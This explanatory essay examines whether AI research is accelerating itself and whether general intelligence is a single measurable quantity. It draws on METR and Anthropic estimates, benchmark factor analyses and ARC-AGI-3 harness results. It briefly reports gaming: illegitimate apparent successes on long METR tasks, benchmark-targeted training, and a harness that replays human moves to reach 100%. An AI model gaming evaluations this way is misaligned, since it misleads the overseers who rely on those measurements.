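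Suppose that *r* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.4, so *r* + *ch* is 0.8. When *A* doubles, the amount of improvement per year rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. It would have to double to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls to 87% of what it was. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *h* rises to 1, the total is 1.1. Doubling *A* then raises the amount of improvement by a factor of 2.14, and the growth rate rises by about 7%.

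So replacing every researcher with AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong because better machines may face harder problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another factor, the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If it takes six months to train and test a new model and give it to researchers, several rounds of improvement will take years, even with strong feedback.

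Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results. Their condition holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with about 4 at the 15% threshold. They concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they found that the effect was getting stronger and didn't rule out a change soon.

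Other parts of research can become bottlenecks. Experiments need chips, training needs data, and somebody has to decide which results matter. Anthropic encountered this when Claude began to write more code, since human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole job becomes faster by

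1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If programming takes up half of research time and AI makes it eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.78 times as fast. Research would only become twice as fast even if programming took no time at all.

### How long a task a model can finish

The first step of the narrow argument requires models that can do substantial technical work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this ability using tasks whose length is the time they take a skilled person. It fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

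Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes. Extending the usual S-shaped curve through these two points would give a horizon of about two minutes at a 95% success rate. That extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a horizon of almost five hours doesn't mean that an employer could leave the model alone for an afternoon. The model can still be useful for long tasks if somebody can easily recognise a good result, because it can try again when it fails.

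METR earlier estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year (*METR Time Horizons*). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate, with horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023, or growing about seven times a year. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect even faster growth, because they think a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

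Some evidence counts against this. According to Metavert, the 80% horizon has stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the 50% horizon. If models were learning a general ability to correct their errors, that gap would probably narrow. METR's reviewers also judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, which means the longest horizons are too high. By October 2026, METR's published table was missing every newer frontier model, so it can't show whether the trend continued.

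### Measurements inside the laboratories

AI companies produce their own figures for how much research their models do, and they have a commercial reason to publish impressive ones. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. By a more relevant measure, the company's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Extending the trend to full automation in 2027 also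 requires assuming that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first 26%.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it successfully completed. The writer Ramez Naam argued the same month that OpenAI's models had shown no clear improvement on tasks from the company's real research. A system that needs help can still save a researcher time, so Naam's claim is compatible with OpenAI's. But OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, requires much more.

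Newer evidence comes from outside the companies, though it is not entirely independent of them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

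The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The 1.9 figure also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In the system card (the safety and test report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 using data that included fewer of these models.

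METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current effect to AI assistance, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the following year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more and was not confident in its latest view.

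Employees gave much higher figures for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. These answers came from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and METR's past research had found that people judge such gains badly. Even if the employees were right, by Amdahl's law a 12-fold speed-up would only double the pace of research if it applied to about 55% of the work and the rest went no faster.

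Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its account is therefore better evidence than Anthropic's alone, but readers still have to take it on trust.

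Anthropic's own judgement changed quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI research makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

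On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. One reason to act on forecasts is that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for anyone else to judge them.

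Research can double in pace without reaching the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because a tool can speed it up once and then have no further effect. Their condition also holds staff and computing power constant, whereas Anthropic was adding both. METR's findings make it more likely than the September estimate suggested that the loop is approaching the threshold, but they don't show that the loop has crossed it.

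Whether the loop leads to general intelligence depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues say that narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, could improve rapidly while the broad ones needed for most economically valuable work improve slowly. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score and train on. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would explain why their results differ. If so, some of the measured acceleration is in skills that Anthropic sells and uses in its own research. Those skills could help researchers build a broader model, but only if the researchers, or the systems that assist them, can measure progress on work that can't be scored automatically.

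## Whether generality is a single quantity

If a model gets much better at coding but hardly better at anything else, it isn't obvious whether it has become more general or just more lopsided. The idea of AI moving from narrow to general assumes a single scale, with Deep Blue near the bottom, people somewhere in the middle, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) at the top. There are philosophical and mathematical reasons to doubt that such a scale exists, but some test data seem to support it.

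### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "linear model" for the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, in a single order from less to more intelligent. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence still depend on the model, because they require a single quantity that grows.

To build the scale, somebody has to list the tasks, give each one a weight and combine the results. The outcome can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

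| | Chess | Conversation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| System B | 30 | 80 | 20 |

With equal weights, A averages 50 and B about 43. If conversation counts double, A falls to 42.5 and B rises to 52.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no weighting is privileged. They say that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will always give a very different number. A formula that penalizes incompetence at important tasks doesn't help, since somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

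Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that using human abilities to set the weights favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily but can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. This is a good objection to treating human abilities as the measure of intelligence in general. It matters less for judging whether a machine can do people's work, because human tasks are then the right ones to test.

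Some comparisons still make sense without a single scale. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. In their nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But when each of two systems is broader than the other in some respect, neither is simply more general.

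A superhuman skill therefore doesn't show how general a system is. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but those scores may not go together with wider abilities in machines, even if they do in people. Nor does a silly error show how general a system is. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions that a machine might not. A single strange mistake reveals only one blind spot, but mistakes across many ordinary tasks would be evidence of a narrow range. Even a rare mistake can matter a lot to an employer who can't predict it.

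### A weighting without people

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition includes a weighting that makes no reference to human beings. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum is over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent that earns 0.9 in an environment with a 5-bit program adds 0.9/32, or about 0.028, to its score. The same reward in an environment with a 20-bit program adds less than a millionth.

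No general procedure can calculate *K*, so nobody can use the formula directly as a test. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. If an environment's shortest program is ten bits shorter in one language than in another, the environment's weight is 1,024 times as large in the first language. For any two general-purpose languages, this difference in length has a limit that holds for all environments, but the limit may be hundreds of bits. Whether Model X or Model Y scores higher can therefore depend on which language is used.

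### No free lunch

A mathematical result called the no free lunch theorem seems to count more directly against generality. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for search and optimisation methods in 1997. The version for learning is easy to see in a small case.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label "yes" or "no". There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of labels. A learner sees that A is "yes" and B is "no", and has to guess C. Two worlds are left:

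| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | yes | no | yes |
| The other world | yes | no | no |

Any guess about C is right in one of the two worlds and wrong in the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels A and B could have, so each learner is right about C in exactly four of the eight worlds. A sophisticated learning program does no better on this average than one that always answers "yes".

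So learning needs assumptions. If C looks like A, and things that look alike share a label nine times out of ten, the learner should guess "yes" and will be right 90% of the time. The learner can't justify that assumption from the two labels it has seen alone.

The theorem doesn't rule out broad competence in our world, because it counts every possible world equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion ways to assign the labels, and programs of 20 bits or fewer can describe at most one in 512 of them. Our world has a lot of pattern. Objects stay where somebody put them, and similar causes usually have similar effects. Assuming these patterns helps with cooking, driving and medicine, so a learner that does so can do well at all three. It will do badly in worlds without them, but nobody needs it to work there.

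Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. They are right that no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But the theorem relies on equal weighting, which doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula because it gives simpler environments more weight. A measure can also be useful even if no system reaches the maximum score.

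Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another. The gain in programming from practice at mathematics is a counterexample.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. He said that people are terrible at chess compared with machines, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through many lines of play.

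The example shows that human skill has limits, but not that human intelligence is narrow. People can learn chess, Go and thousands of other games, even if a machine beats them at each one. Tasks that people can't learn at all, such as navigating with a bat's sonar, would be better evidence for LeCun's claim.

Demis Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory.

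The distinction between general and universal is fair, but the appeal to Turing machines doesn't support it. As Turing noted in 1950, a universal machine still needs somebody to program it for each new job.

The claim about learning is also false if read strictly. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. The second program produces a computable sequence, and the first predicts every digit of it wrongly, however much time and memory it has. If a brain is a Turing machine, there is such a sequence for it too. Hassabis's claim is easier to defend if "data" can include instructions, since a person with paper and pencil can follow any written rules, but so can a laptop.

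His reply about chess was stronger. He found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A defender of LeCun could answer that engineers use the same planning and spatial reasoning that hunters did. That may be true, but a specialisation in hunting that extends to aircraft design is broad enough for most of what people mean by "general".

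In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied to Hassabis. They argued that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose each case has 60 yes-or-no features, and a problem assigns an answer to every combination. There are about 10^18 combinations, so a table of arbitrary answers needs about 10^18 binary digits. Turing's highest estimate of the brain's capacity was 10^15 binary digits, a thousand times too small to store even one such table. But nobody needs a machine to learn a random table of answers, and every finite machine has a limit of this kind. A system restricted to this small fraction of possible problems could still learn nearly every cognitive task a human can, which is enough to meet the common-sense definition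 of AGI.

### Folding proteins and folding laundry

Both sides accept that finite systems specialise, so much of this dispute is about terminology. They also disagree on the more practical question of what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that adapt quickly to important tasks and become specialists in them. Their example of success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which was accurate because it was designed and trained for that one problem. They think the same AI should not both predict protein shapes and do household chores such as folding laundry.

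They have two arguments besides the budget. One is negative transfer, where tasks compete for a network's capacity or require opposite changes to its weights. The other is that some large models now use only part of the network for each input, which amounts to specialisation inside the model.

Negative transfer occurs, but not as a general rule, since training on a mixture of subjects did little harm in the Guru experiments. The argument about specialised parts makes the slogan harder to test. If one model can use some of its weights to predict protein structures and others to fold laundry, a company could sell a single system that does both.

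AlphaFold also illustrates only half of the proposal. It is an excellent specialist, but it can't adapt to laundry or to most other scientific problems. People at DeepMind adapted it to its task. A machine that could make itself a specialist at any important task would be general in the sense that Chollet and others care about, which is the ability to learn.

### What benchmark scores have in common

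Psychologists have long asked whether general intelligence in people is a single quantity. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence. If AI models' scores on different tests also rise and fall together, one number may describe them fairly well, even if philosophers disagree about how to weight the tests.

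The usual method is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, this first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With five unrelated tests, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance, even though it reflects no common ability. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60%, and at 0.9 it is 92%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the method to language models, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% on human tests. It also cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac.

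Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports another analysis, using a wider range of newer benchmarks. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases.

| Analysis | Data | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
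| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | The same | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 models, 4 benchmarks | 92% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 models, 4 benchmarks | 64% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the share depends on the number and choice of tests. But in every analysis, one common factor accounts for much of the variation.

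A common factor in benchmark scores need not reflect a common ability. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer language models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Krakauer's adjustment for release date lowered his figure by 13 points, so time explains part of the pattern but not most of it. Money may explain some of the rest, since a company with more chips and researchers can improve its models at everything at once.

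Krakauer thinks the common factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length, but his figure for that period comes from only four models. When he removed the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor.

The average is weak evidence for this, because the subtraction would produce it even if no model specialised. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the common factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

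Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores, and the scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

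A smaller second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives positive weights to tasks for agents and negative weights to video and very hard mathematics, and it is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Epoch AI is more persuaded by the money that laboratories spend on training environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task.

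All these analyses also cover only language models, whose makers try to improve nearly all their abilities. They leave out chess programs and AlphaFold because those systems can't take the tests. The common factor therefore describes how broad models differ from one another, but it can't show that narrow and broad systems belong on the same scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common factor into a number. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and that a model with capability *C* should have a score of about

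1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer estimates all these values together, from models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Because the sets of tests overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests, even after the old tests have become too easy to be useful.

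The scale of Epoch AI's capabilities index is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index has no maximum and no score that corresponds to AGI. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, partly because a model can score 160 in mathematics and only 155 overall.

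The size of a gain is harder to interpret than the ranking. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Suppose the best models of three successive years have values of 100, 110 and 130, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. A different scale could label the same models 100, 110 and 120 without changing their order, and the acceleration would disappear. One reason to prefer the scale given by Epoch AI's formula is that equal steps on it multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic relied on an index of this kind, so it also depends on the choice of scale.

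### An uneven profile

A factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks, because the models don't differ in it. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this problem by starting from a list of human abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from decades of research on human test scores. It scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

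| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Users can partly make up for the missing memory by putting a lot of text into the context window. The paper calls this a workaround that hides the weakness, and predicts that it will fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

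The paper weights the abilities equally to emphasise breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It recommends reporting the whole profile of scores, noting that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability shouldn't compensate for failure in another, and shows how much the overall score depends on the way the separate scores are combined. From an earlier version of the same ten scores, he calculates 58% for GPT-5 with the ordinary average and 16% with the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. His preferred measure, which averages over a range of such methods, gives 24%.

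The geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on the value Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. He uses a ten-thousandth of 1%, because a single zero would make the whole mean zero. If he had used 1%, the mean would have been about 39%. If GPT-5 had actually scored 30% for memory storage, the mean would be about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by only three points. Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on a hard test of abstract reasoning are closer to his 24% than to 58%, but agreement with one chosen test is weak support for a formula. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y are a fair description of these numbers.

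In August 2026, the project website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can't tell from this framework how far the gap has closed since GPT-5.

GPT-5 equals or exceeds GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so every method that rewards higher scores puts it ahead, whatever the weights, and it is reasonable to call it more general. An educated adult, who scores 10 out of 10 on every ability, also seems to be ahead of GPT-5 whatever the weights, but only because the framework caps scores at 10. A model gets no extra credit for knowing more than any person does or for reading a book in seconds. Without the cap, GPT-5 would be ahead of the adult on some abilities and behind on others, and their order would depend on the weights.

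## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and on paid work

Scores on known tasks, even when combined, don't show how much practice a system needed to reach them. A laboratory that knows roughly what questions will be on a test can train its model on thousands of similar ones until the score rises. MuZero's Atari scores are genuine, but it needed weeks of nonstop play on each game to reach them, so they are poor evidence of how it would do at a game it had never played.

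Researchers have tried to get around this by giving a system tasks it hasn't practised and measuring how much experience it needs, or by giving it whole jobs of the kind people pay for.

### Ten examples or ten million

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill takes the first approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he made that efficiency relative to three things:

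- *Prior knowledge* is what the system has before practice begins, such as the piece values in a chess program.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during practice.
- *The difficulty of generalising* is how far the test differs from anything in the practice. Repeating a memorised sum has no such difficulty, while a game with new rules has a lot.

For a given level of skill at one task, the definition comes down to roughly

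efficiency = *G* / (*P* + *E*)

where *G* is the difficulty of generalising, *P* is prior knowledge and *E* is experience. The full version averages over many tasks and measures all three by the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

Suppose two learners reach the same score at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. For simplicity, we can count prior knowledge in examples too. If both began with knowledge equivalent to 1,000 examples, the first has used 1,010 in total and the second 10,001,000, so the first is about 9,900 times as efficient. But if a programmer had built knowledge equivalent to ten million examples into the first learner, its total would be 10,000,010, and the two would be almost equally efficient.

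This makes it hard to judge a language model that picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt, because the model was already trained on a large part of the web, which may have included the task. Whether that training counts as prior knowledge or experience matters little, since the formula adds the two. People also start with a lot of knowledge, from evolution and childhood. Chollet therefore wanted tests that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist when they move.

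His first such test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, tells the history of the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger improved scores little. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The foundation made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. An average puzzle in it takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the original.

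### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. For example, a player might find that one key moves a red block, that a grey bar stops it, and that clicking on a distant cell removes the bar, but still have to guess where the block should go. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

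The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that random play would almost never finish a level after the first, which serves as a tutorial. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

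The score depends on the number of actions a system takes. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level as

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the median number taken by first-time human players who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed.

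Suppose a game has five levels, and the human figure is 20 actions for each. A system finishes the first level in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 80, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11%

A score that only counted completed levels, with the same weights, would be 40%. The squaring therefore greatly lowers the score of a system that finds the answer by trying everything.

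The test counts only actions that affect the game, so a system may compute for an hour before each move without penalty. It therefore measures how few actions the system needs, regardless of the time or money spent.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people. Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two finished it. A typical person can't solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

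### One model, two scores

Commercial models' scores started close to zero and then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played; both models still scored below 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for one model in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures.

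| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Reported December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reported December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

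A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task, and it determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses conversations that grow too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That is room for about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each, and a long game can take hundreds of moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history was condensed.

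Memory seems to have mattered even more for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard harness it scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps.

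Headlines exaggerated the speed of progress by comparing Astra's 99.9%, scored with an adapter, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise in two months.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions, presumably by writing itself good notes. But the adapter is the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as a person does, because the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move either. OpenAI's products also use the adapter's kind of memory for ordinary work.

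A harness built for the games themselves can raise scores sharply, though not on every game. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% either way. Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. It reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. The team reported that figure itself, and its method replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. The foundation doesn't count scores on public games as progress, and to show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human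 moves.

These results do show that models can often solve the games if something around them organises their work. That organising counts as part of the system's intelligence if the system came up with it, as when ARC Prize observed Astra recording a game in its own shorthand. But if a researcher who has seen the games tells a model how to explore them, some of the credit belongs to the researcher.

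With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It still didn't call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules, a fixed format and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Astra's efficiency was also limited to the number of actions. At maximum effort on the Standard harness, the test cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

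### When laboratories train for novelty

A hidden game is one the model has never played, but if the model has practised thousands of similar games, the hidden one may be new only in its details. In Chollet's terms, the practice raises *E* and lowers *G*, so the same score is evidence of much less intelligence.

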